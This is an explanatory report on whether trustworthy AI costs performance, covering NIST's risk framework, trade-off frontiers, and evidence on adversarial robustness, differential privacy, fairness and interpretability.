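# Does trustworthy AI cost performance, and should AI risk management pursue benefits?

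## What are trustworthiness and performance, and when do they trade off?

Standards and laws commonly use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI systems that people have good reason to rely on because they work as intended, keep people safe, protect their privacy, treat them fairly and produce results that people can understand. Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with a system, judging how likely and how serious it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Governments and standards bodies have written frameworks that combine the two. These frameworks often claim that making a system trustworthy lowers its risks without making it worse at its job, and that risk management should pursue an AI system's benefits as well as limit its harms.

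Both claims can be traced to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In August 2022 it released for comment the second draft of a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), trustworthy systems should keep risk under a high degree of control while "retaining a high level of performance quality". NIST called this a "difficult goal" and expected that pursuing it would involve trade-offs. The statement was therefore an aspiration, and citing it as a finding that trustworthy AI does not reduce performance leaves out the caveat about trade-offs.

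NIST cut this sentence from the final version, published in January 2023. The section on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), keeps the sentences on either side almost word for word, but replaces this one with a call for "balancing tradeoffs among the trustworthiness characteristics", which does not mention performance. Some other edits to the section play down trade-offs, while others emphasize them. The final text says trade-offs are "usually" involved, where the draft said "always". But it also says accuracy and robustness can be in tension, where the draft called them interdependent, and it opens with examples of conflict that the draft's opening lacked: interpretability against privacy, interpretability against predictive accuracy, and privacy techniques that lose accuracy when data are sparse.

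A weaker, related claim remains elsewhere in the final text. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says that risk management helps developers and users understand the limits of their models, which "can improve overall system performance". This claim is about the process of managing risk. An organisation that examines its system closely will find faults, and fixing them improves the system, but it does not follow that fairness or privacy can be added without reducing performance. The second claim comes from the same pages, where NIST offers ways to "maximize positive impacts", although frameworks differ on whether risk includes good outcomes at all.

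NIST is replacing version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for comment in December. Version 1.0 is still the latest finished edition.

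### The seven characteristics

A trustworthiness characteristic is a property that a framework requires of a trustworthy AI system. Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has seven, and NIST takes several of the definitions from international standards.

| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it goes on doing so without failure for a given time under given conditions |
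| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorised access, withstands attacks and unexpected events, and degrades gracefully when it has to |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes |
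| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached a result, and what the result means for the purpose at hand |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system's design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facets of their identity |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers and users deal with discrimination and with bias from institutions, from data and algorithms, and from human judgment |

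NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The diagram shows "accountable and transparent" along the side because it applies to all the others.

Performance is how well a system achieves its intended purpose. Accuracy is one measure of it, and for a system that sorts cases, it is the share the system gets right. Validity, on the definition that NIST borrows, is proof that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, which is nearly the same thing as performance. A system that does its job badly is not valid, and a system that is not valid is not trustworthy, so a trustworthy system cannot perform badly. To that extent, the first claim is true by definition and doesn't need experimental support.

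The definition, though, guarantees only a minimum level of performance. Suppose a hospital requires a tool that detects 90% of fractures. Its engineers have a model that detects 96%, and adding a privacy measure lowers that to 92%. The tool is still valid, but it misses four more fractures in every hundred. Whether trustworthiness reduces performance above that minimum is the factual question worth testing.

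How far the claim is true by definition also depends on whose list of characteristics one uses. In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025), Sean Steinle of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, defines trustworthiness as the whole value of a model and performance as its "narrower competency in a task". Steinle takes NIST to hold that the other characteristics become relevant only once performance is reasonable. But the paper also describes rival lists, some of which do not require performance first. DecodingTrust, a set of tests for language models, covers eight characteristics, including toxicity, stereotype bias and three kinds of robustness, but none of them is plain competence at ordinary tasks. A model could in principle score highest on all eight and still be of little use, which would not be possible under NIST's scheme.

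Some of the seven characteristics are not really properties of a system. NIST published comments on its draft from Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade, who objected that a system cannot be accountable because praise, blame and penalties fall on the people and organisations behind it. The objection is reasonable, and NIST partly accepts it in the final version, where accountability and transparency also concern a system's external setting. This matters for trade-offs because naming a responsible manager does not change the model, so it cannot by itself lower the model's accuracy, though it could have other drawbacks.

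### Three senses of cost

People who say that trustworthiness "costs" something may mean a loss of performance that no method could avoid, a loss that comes with current methods, or extra money, time and computing. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) gives the best general account of unavoidable loss among recent work, though it argues for a view more than it reports experiments. It restates four characteristics as requirements that a model's behaviour stay the same under some change. A robust model keeps its performance when the population or the measuring instrument changes. A fair model treats people the same when a protected attribute such as sex changes. A private model comes out nearly the same whether or not its training data included any one person's record. An explainable model ignores irrelevant changes to its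 input and responds predictably to relevant ones.

Accuracy, in their account, works differently. They measure it by the expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $X$ is what the model observes about a case, $f(X)$ is its prediction, $Y$ is the true answer, $\ell$ is a penalty for the difference between them, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the data come. A lower value is better. Training that drives this number down pushes a model to use every pattern in the data that helps to predict $Y$, including patterns that fairness, privacy or robustness forbids. If a forbidden pattern carries information that the model can get nowhere else, giving it up must cost accuracy.

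Suppose a health agency publishes the number of people in a village who have a certain disease. Removing one patient's record would lower the true count by one. Suppose also that a privacy rule requires any given figure to be nearly as likely to be published with that record as without it. The agency cannot obey this rule and also publish the exact count every time, so it has to blur the figure.

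The same case shows that an unavoidable loss may be trivial. The blur only has to hide one person, so it need not grow with the population. An error of three or four people ruins a count of ten but makes no practical difference to a count of ten million. This is why NIST's example of privacy reducing accuracy includes the condition "data sparsity". A proof that some loss must occur doesn't establish how large the loss is, which is usually what a developer needs to know.

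Other losses come from present methods, and better methods can shrink them. Binkyte and colleagues think many familiar trade-offs are of this kind. They propose causal modelling, in which developers map which factors cause which others and then block only the objectionable causal paths. A medical model might ignore sex where it stands in for past discrimination but still use it where it changes the risk of a disease. A cruder method that removes everything correlated with sex would also remove the medical information, and its users would conclude that fairness reduces accuracy. In a simulation with synthetic data, they report gains on all four characteristics at once with no loss of accuracy.

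That result shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is common, because whoever makes up the data knows the causes behind them. Developers of real systems mostly don't know the causes behind their data, and the paper concedes that observational data alone cannot, in general, separate stable causes from accidental correlations.

Part of the remedy is also to change how performance is measured. Besides ordinary accuracy, Binkyte and colleagues define interventional accuracy, which is the same expected loss computed on data from a changed world. Suppose a model that reads chest scans has learned that one hospital's scanner leaves a mark on the images of its sickest patients. Using the mark helps the model on test images from that hospital but misleads it everywhere else. If a developer stops the model from using the mark, accuracy will fall on the old test and rise in other hospitals.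 Robustness has reduced performance if performance means the score on the old test. But if it means how well the model reads scans in many hospitals, which is its purpose, then the old score was too high and the developer has given up nothing real. Some disagreements over trade-offs are about which test measures the model's purpose.

The remaining sense of cost is money, time and computing, which a system may require without losing any accuracy. A bank that has an employee review each loan its model refuses may make better decisions, but it has to pay the employee and its customers wait longer. Similarly, an engineer can be right that a project lost no accuracy while a manager is right that it was delayed by six months. NIST recognises such costs when it advises organisations to consider the resources that transparency and accountability measures take, and the need to protect proprietary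 information. In the draft, NIST added that small and medium-sized organisations may face different difficulties from large ones.

### The trade-off frontier

We can tell whether improving one property worsens another only by comparing the available alternatives. For example, four hypothetical models might decide the same kind of case, each with its own accuracy and its own gap in error rates between two groups of people. A 12-point gap could mean that a model errs on 4% of one group and 16% of the other.

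| Model | Accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 12 points |
| B | 94% | 5 points |
| C | 93% | 2 points |
| D | 90% | 5 points |

B is better than A because it is equally accurate and much fairer. It is also better than D, which has the same gap but is four points less accurate. Someone who cares only about accuracy and the gap has no reason to choose A or D. Choosing between B and C involves a trade-off, since C has a gap three points smaller but is one point less accurate. B and C form the trade-off frontier (economists call it the Pareto frontier), the set of designs in which one property cannot improve without another getting worse.

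People's conclusions about trade-offs depend on which two models they compare. A company that replaces A with B finds that fairness improves with no loss of accuracy. One that replaces D with C finds that both improve, and may conclude that there is no trade-off. One that replaces A with C reports losing one point of accuracy to gain ten points of fairness. That is true of the two models but misleading, because switching to B would have gained seven of those points with no loss of accuracy. Only the comparison between B and C measures the trade-off at the frontier, where gaining the last three points of fairness means losing one point of accuracy.

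The frontier can move. If someone builds a model with 94% accuracy and a 2-point gap, B and C are no longer on it, and C's one-point loss of accuracy reflected the methods available at the time. If a proof shows that no such model can exist, the loss is unavoidable.

The choice between B and C is a value judgement that calculation alone can't settle. C is better for anyone who would give up more than a third of a point of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point; otherwise, B is better. NIST likewise holds that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its extent, but that how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. It says organisations should resolve trade-offs openly and be able to justify the result.

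With more than two properties, many models end up on the frontier. Steinle took published scores for language models from DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, a similar set of tests, and discarded every model that some other model beat outright. This never removed more than 48% of the models, because a model that leads on even one characteristic stays on the frontier, however poorly it scores on the rest. On DecodingTrust, for example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 on six of the eight characteristics, including fairness and privacy, but above it on two kinds of robustness, so neither beats the other outright.

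Steinle's own method was to draw many random sets of weights for the characteristics, add up each model's weighted scores, and count how often each model came first. About half of the models that had passed the first test came first under none of the 100 million sets of weights. In the invented example, the same would happen to a model with 93.2% accuracy and a gap of 4.5 points. Neither B nor C beats it on both measures, but under any weights at least one of them has a better total. Being on the frontier is therefore weak evidence that a model is a good choice when the list of properties is long. These comparisons also can't show how good a model could be, because they cover only models that companies had already built.

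Most disputes about the first claim depend on whether a system starts on the frontier. Many probably do not, because machine-learning research has long put predictive accuracy first, as Binkyte and colleagues point out, and a team that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer B to A, or even to notice that they differ. Such a team may well be able to make its first improvements in fairness without reducing accuracy, but a team that has already found B has no such improvements left to make.

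An experiment can therefore understate or overstate how much trustworthiness reduces performance. If researchers add a protective measure to a poorly tuned system and improve the tuning at the same time, they may credit the measure with a gain that came from the tuning. If they apply a crude measure to a well-tuned system, they may blame the trustworthiness property for a loss that a better method would have avoided. A fair test puts equal effort into the protected and unprotected systems, then compares the best version of each.

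## Do robustness and privacy cost accuracy?

With current methods, a model that resists attack, or that protects the privacy of the people whose records it was trained on, usually scores lower on ordinary tests than a model built for accuracy alone. The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, and researchers disagree about how much of it better methods could remove.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

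An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Ordinary image classifiers have almost no defence against such inputs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested a network that correctly labelled 93.8% of ordinary photographs, but none after the researchers altered them. The network's standard accuracy was therefore 93.8%. Its robust accuracy, the share of cases it still gets right when an attacker may change each input within a set limit, was zero.

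The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers a model's expected loss on the data as they are. Adversarial training instead lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|u\|\le s}\ell(f(X+u),Y)\right],$$

where $u$ is the attacker's change and $s$ is the largest change allowed. At each step, the training program searches for the change that most increases the loss on each example, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered examples. The search makes training slower, and robust models may also need more data.

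Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, asked whether a developer with unlimited computing and data would still lose accuracy. They constructed an artificial problem in which the answer is yes. Each case belongs to one of two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and the model sees one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

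The strong feature gives the right class with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve centred at $\eta y$, slightly on the correct side of zero, so alone it predicts the class little better than a coin toss. The average of the weak features is a much better predictor because it has the same centre but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\eta=3/\sqrt{d}$, the centre is three standard deviations from zero, and the average falls on the correct side more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, this requires an $\eta$ of only 0.03.

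An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06 in this example, can move the centre of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features look as if they came from the wrong class. The accuracy of a model that averages them drops from above 99% to below 1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change this small cannot flip it.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no model can avoid the problem. If a classifier has standard accuracy $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

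$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At $p=0.95$ and 99% standard accuracy, that is 19%. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak ones point to the right class. A model that errs on only 1% of all cases can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker produces the same kind of conflict in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. Because the two kinds of conflict are indistinguishable to the model, it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases too, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

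A model that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attacker. Giving up four points of standard accuracy therefore gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy. The loss is unavoidable in this problem, but anyone who expects frequent attacks would accept it.

### Is the loss unavoidable for real images?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered cases in this construction are not proper adversarial examples. A photograph of a cat with faint noise added is still a photograph of a cat. In the construction, though, the attacker gives a case the weak features of a genuine member of the other class, so it's debatable whether a good model should keep its original answer.

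Yang and colleagues have a more far-reaching reply. The two classes in the construction overlap, so a member of one can look exactly like a member of the other. To check whether this happens in four standard image collections, they found the closest pair of images with different labels in each. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, turning one image of that pair into the other would mean changing some pixel by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in standard tests may change each pixel by only 0.031. The margin was narrowest for photographs of house numbers, where the distance was about three times the attack size after the researchers set aside three faulty images.

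They then proved that this separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier compares each input with every image that could occur in any class and gives it the class of the nearest one. An image that an attacker moves by less than $r$ is still nearer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier labels every image correctly, attacked or not.

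Both theorems are correct, but they apply to different data. Yang and colleagues give good reason to think that clear photographs resemble their case more than the artificial one, though they acknowledge that they measured collections of images, not the populations those images came from. Their proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not how to train one. Building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. The proof also doesn't cover tasks whose classes overlap, as scans of healthy tissue and of very early disease might.

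Present methods may lose accuracy on photographs because what they learn in training doesn't carry over well to new images. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network got 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images right but only 83.5% of new ones, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network. A standard remedy is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout, the best robust method's loss of standard accuracy fell from 3.5 points to 1.5 on house numbers, but only from 8.3 to 7.4 on CIFAR-10. Another explanation, which *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran, is that robust classification needs more complex models than researchers have been using.

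### How large is the gap?

Papers on robust models rarely report how well an ordinary model of the same design performs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for 186 robust models published from 2018 to 2024. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

| Test | Average loss against an ordinary model of the same design | Average loss against the best ordinary model | Standard accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
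|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 4.0 points | 7.7 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 7.9 points | 12.0 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 8.5 points | 17.9 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |

Comparing models of the same design better measures how much accuracy is lost to robustness, though Bunzel could do this exactly for only 90 of the models. Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model also counts differences in design, but is closer to what a buyer would give up. Both averages include old and weak models, and the gap is shrinking. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary score rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. Bunzel took the ordinary scores from published work and did not train the two kinds of model side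 by side, so these figures estimate the loss of accuracy without ensuring that both kinds received equal effort.

Averages also hide how much the loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used in training. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for four network designs on 100 ImageNet classes. Training against the weakest attack changed standard accuracy by less than a third of a point in three of them and by 2.5 points in the fourth, while robust accuracy rose by more than 20 points in all four. Training against an attack twelve times as strong lowered standard accuracy by between 7 and 16 points.

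Some of the remaining loss comes from methods that do not yet achieve the best possible trade-off. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a training method that raised a network's standard accuracy on ImageNet from 64.0% with standard adversarial training to 65.5%, and also raised its robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

### When robustness improves performance

If a system has to work under attack, its accuracy under attack is part of its performance. Yang and colleagues point out that most inputs in practice are natural, so a designer may be tempted to do without robustness. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the ordinary network scored 93.8% on natural images and 0% under attack, while their most robust network without dropout scored 84.5% and 48.6%. By these figures, the robust network gets more images right overall once attackers alter about one in six. If a successful attack does much more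 damage than an ordinary mistake, the robust network is the better choice even when attacks are much rarer.

Adversarial training can raise standard accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits, where the altered examples worked as extra training data. As they added real examples, the advantage shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate than those trained normally.

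Robustness to changes in the data differs from robustness to attack, and its benefit is more direct. In *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* (2025), researchers trained a model on two simulations of the universe and tested it on two others. Making the model less sensitive to the choice of simulation increased its errors on the first two and reduced them on the unseen ones. Past a certain point, more robustness increased errors on the unseen simulations too, because the model was discarding useful information. It's less clear that robustness to attack also makes a model robust to changes in the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) offers a theory of the connection, but its experiments use mainly synthetic data.

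### Differential privacy

Language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them, including personal details. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the finished model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the model that training produces from a dataset $D$, and let $D'$ be a dataset that differs from $D$ by one person. Training is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible models,

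$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in O]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter privacy. The $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, unrelated to the error rate in the robustness bound. At $\epsilon=2$, $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 7.4, so one person's data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance. At $\epsilon=1000$, the guarantee gives no meaningful protection against someone trying to work out whether a person's data were used.

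Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. The training program computes a separate gradient for each example, which is the direction in which to adjust the model to reduce its loss on that example. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed length down to that length, which limits how much one example can change the model. It then averages the gradients, adds random noise and updates the model. An accounting program tracks how much of the privacy budget the whole run uses, and the developer sets the noise to keep the total within the limit.

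Clipping gradients discards information, and adding noise obscures what is left. Large batches reduce the damage because the noise only needs to be large enough to mask one example, no matter how many are averaged together.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest openly released model trained this way. Its privacy guarantee is $\epsilon\le 2$ with $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$, and each training update averaged over about 518,000 examples.

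The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so someone whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection. McKenna and colleagues warn that training on users' data may require a guarantee for each user.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These are four of the seven tests:

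| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 was ahead on all seven tests. VaultGemma and GPT-2 each led on three of the six tests with results for both, and Google's researchers concluded that private training is roughly five years behind non-private training. Privacy is probably not the only cause of the gap, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and training recipe. In return, VaultGemma produced no memorised continuations when the researchers gave it the openings of about a million training passages, whereas every non-private Gemma model produced some.

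McKenna and colleagues studied how such a gap might close. They trained models of 4 million to 778 million parameters with 18 levels of noise, then fitted curves to predict the loss for other combinations of computing, data and privacy budget. More computing keeps improving a model trained without privacy, even at very large scales, but the improvement levels off for a model trained with privacy unless the developer also gathers more data or relaxes the privacy budget. For data from 100 million people at $\epsilon=1$, they estimate that a model of only 114 million parameters gives the best result and that more computing would bring little or no improvement.

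Developers can still recover some of the lost accuracy by using smaller models and larger batches than they would in ordinary training. Choosing the right combination cut the computing needed for similar results by a factor of 5 to 100. But McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take data from a billion people and a generous privacy budget of about $\epsilon=10$. Few organisations could collect data from that many people. VaultGemma could be trained with a stricter budget partly because its privacy guarantee applies to sequences of text rather than people, and its 13 trillion tokens of training data contain billions of sequences.

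Developers can use less computation by starting with an ordinary model and applying privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller, more sensitive dataset. The drop in performance then varies greatly between models. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning at $\epsilon=3$ hurt Gemma 2 2B's performance less than Llama 3.2 1B's on all five measures. On one, Gemma's score fell from 0.98 to 0.85 and Llama's from 0.95 to 0.44. Google's VaultGemma researchers object that this approach leaves the original training data unprotected, so calling the resulting model "private" can give false reassurance.

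### Why small groups lose most

Suppose that, over a whole training run, the noise in some direction adds up to the combined effect of 200 examples. A pattern shared by 20,000 people can be up to a hundred times as strong as that noise, so the model can still learn it, while a pattern found in only 200 people is no stronger than the noise. Clipping can put the smaller group at a further disadvantage because it shrinks large gradients, which a model tends to have on unusual cases that it fits badly.

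Part of this loss is unavoidable. If only one person's record contains a piece of information, a model that reliably learned it would reveal that the record was in the data, which differential privacy rules out. The guarantee weakens gradually as more people share a pattern, so a pattern shared by only five people is nearly as hard to learn. More data helps if it includes more members of the group.

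The best recent evidence concerns rare facts, not groups of people. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each one appeared. When trained without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\epsilon=13$ or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and the threshold would be different in a run as large as VaultGemma's. But the pattern fits VaultGemma's scores, which dropped far more on general knowledge than on social situations.

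Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models tend to fill the gaps with false statements. When they had models write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics, an automated check found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those from Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. For GPT-2, whose training data were older than the articles, the figure was 39.1%.

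Protecting privacy can work against fairness. Binkyte and colleagues cite 2020 research by Pujol and colleagues on cases where the loss of performance falls disproportionately on sensitive groups. For example, a hospital model might keep nearly all its average accuracy while getting much worse for patients with a rare condition.

### When privacy improves performance

Privacy can improve accuracy if it gives a developer access to data that people would otherwise withhold. McKenna and colleagues argue that records of how people use language models reflect real needs better than text collected from the web, but that training on them directly is risky because models memorise training data. A private model trained on the sensitive data should therefore be compared with an ordinary model trained without that data, because a non-private model trained on the same data, though more accurate, isn't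 an option.

McKenna and colleagues did not measure such a gain, but an experiment by Ramesh and colleagues gives an idea of its size. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on encyclopaedia articles written after its original training. On scientific topics, the share of supported claims was 52.1% before fine-tuning, 53.6% after private fine-tuning at $\epsilon=16$ and 56.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, so private fine-tuning produced a little over a third of the ordinary improvement. On AI topics it produced less than a fifth, and at the stricter $\epsilon=8$ the private model scored slightly below the model before fine-tuning. Differences this small may partly be chance, but they suggest that access to a few hundred new documents helps little under strict privacy, and that the argument from access is strongest where the withheld data are plentiful and the patterns in them are common.

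## Do fairness and interpretability cost accuracy?

Fairness and interpretability often reduce accuracy less than robustness or privacy do. In four public-policy settings, researchers removed large gaps between groups while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy. On tabular data, interpretable models often do nearly as well as opaque ones. Language models are harder to make interpretable, and the most interpretable ones so far need at least a hundred times as much computing as ordinary models of similar capability.

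### Why a fairer model can score worse and work better

A fairness rule narrows a developer's choice of models. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models the developer could train, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{fair}}$ those that obey the rule, and $A(f)$ the accuracy of model $f$ on a given set of data. Every model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{fair}}$ is also in $\mathcal{F}$, so

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{fair}}}A(f)\le\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}A(f).$$

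The rule therefore can't raise the best achievable accuracy on those data. If one of the most accurate models already obeys the rule, the best achievable accuracy stays the same. Otherwise it falls, usually because the rule excludes patterns that help to predict the outcome.

But the inequality applies to accuracy on the data, which may misrepresent the people the model will serve. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women have a disease, but doctors recorded all of the men's cases and only half of the women's. A model that reproduces the records perfectly misses 100 ill women, so its real accuracy is 95%. Now suppose a rule requiring the model to flag equal shares of men and women leads it to flag 100 more women. If these are the women the doctors missed, its accuracy falls to 95% on the records but rises to 100% in reality. The model won't find them all, but it can make good guesses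 by flagging women with the same symptoms as the recorded patients.

If the disease really were half as common in women, the same rule would produce 100 false alarms, and a developer can't tell from the records alone which of these is true. Records can also have gaps that more careful record-keeping wouldn't fix. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it granted the loan.

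Poor sampling has a similar effect. Suppose 95% of a model's training cases come from cities, but half of its future patients live in rural areas. Version A of the model errs on 4% of city patients and 20% of rural ones, while version B errs on 6% and 10%. Version A has the lower average error in the training data, 4.8% against 6.2%, but the higher error among future patients, 12% against 8%. Limiting the gap between the groups to five points would exclude version A and leave the more accurate model for those patients.

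### When fairness measures conflict with each other

Some apparent drawbacks of fairness are unrelated to accuracy. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both claims can be true, and that the equal reliability helps explain the disparity ProPublica found.

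Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. In a group of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

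$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Here is the arithmetic for 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
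| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

To bring 20% down to 5% without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss 80% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

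The conflict is between two ideas of fairness, and better prediction eases it. With a PPV of 0.95, the false-positive rates in the table would be about 4% and 1%, and with perfect prediction both would be zero. As long as prediction is imperfect, someone has to decide which errors matter most. Chouldechova also stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a tool that passes a statistical test may still do unjustified harm, depending on how courts use it.

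### Four public-policy settings

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured the loss of accuracy from making models fairer in programmes that can help only a few of the people who need it. They argue that the worst unfairness in such programmes is to overlook people in need, so they compared groups by recall, the share of those people the programme reaches. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that were actually at risk.

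Three of the settings came from work with governments. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, San José in California had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. The fourth used public data from a site where teachers raise money for their classrooms. In each, the researchers trained many kinds of model on past data, used the next period to choose a model and set a separate cut-off score for each group, and tested the result on a later period. The cut-offs equalised recall across groups without changing the total number selected.

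Before the adjustment, the disparities in recall ranged from 50% in Kansas to as much as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced them and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. The small size of these changes is better evidence that the adjustment barely affected precision than their lack of statistical significance, which alone would prove little with so few test periods.

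A plausible reason is that the adjustment only exchanges people near the cut-off. Suppose a programme for 500 people replaces 50 from one group, each with a 52% chance of needing help, with 50 from another, each with a 50% chance. On average it reaches one fewer person in need, and precision falls by 0.2 points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in programmes with room for many more people, or where a model predicts need much less accurately for one group than for another. They also tested only one measure of fairness.

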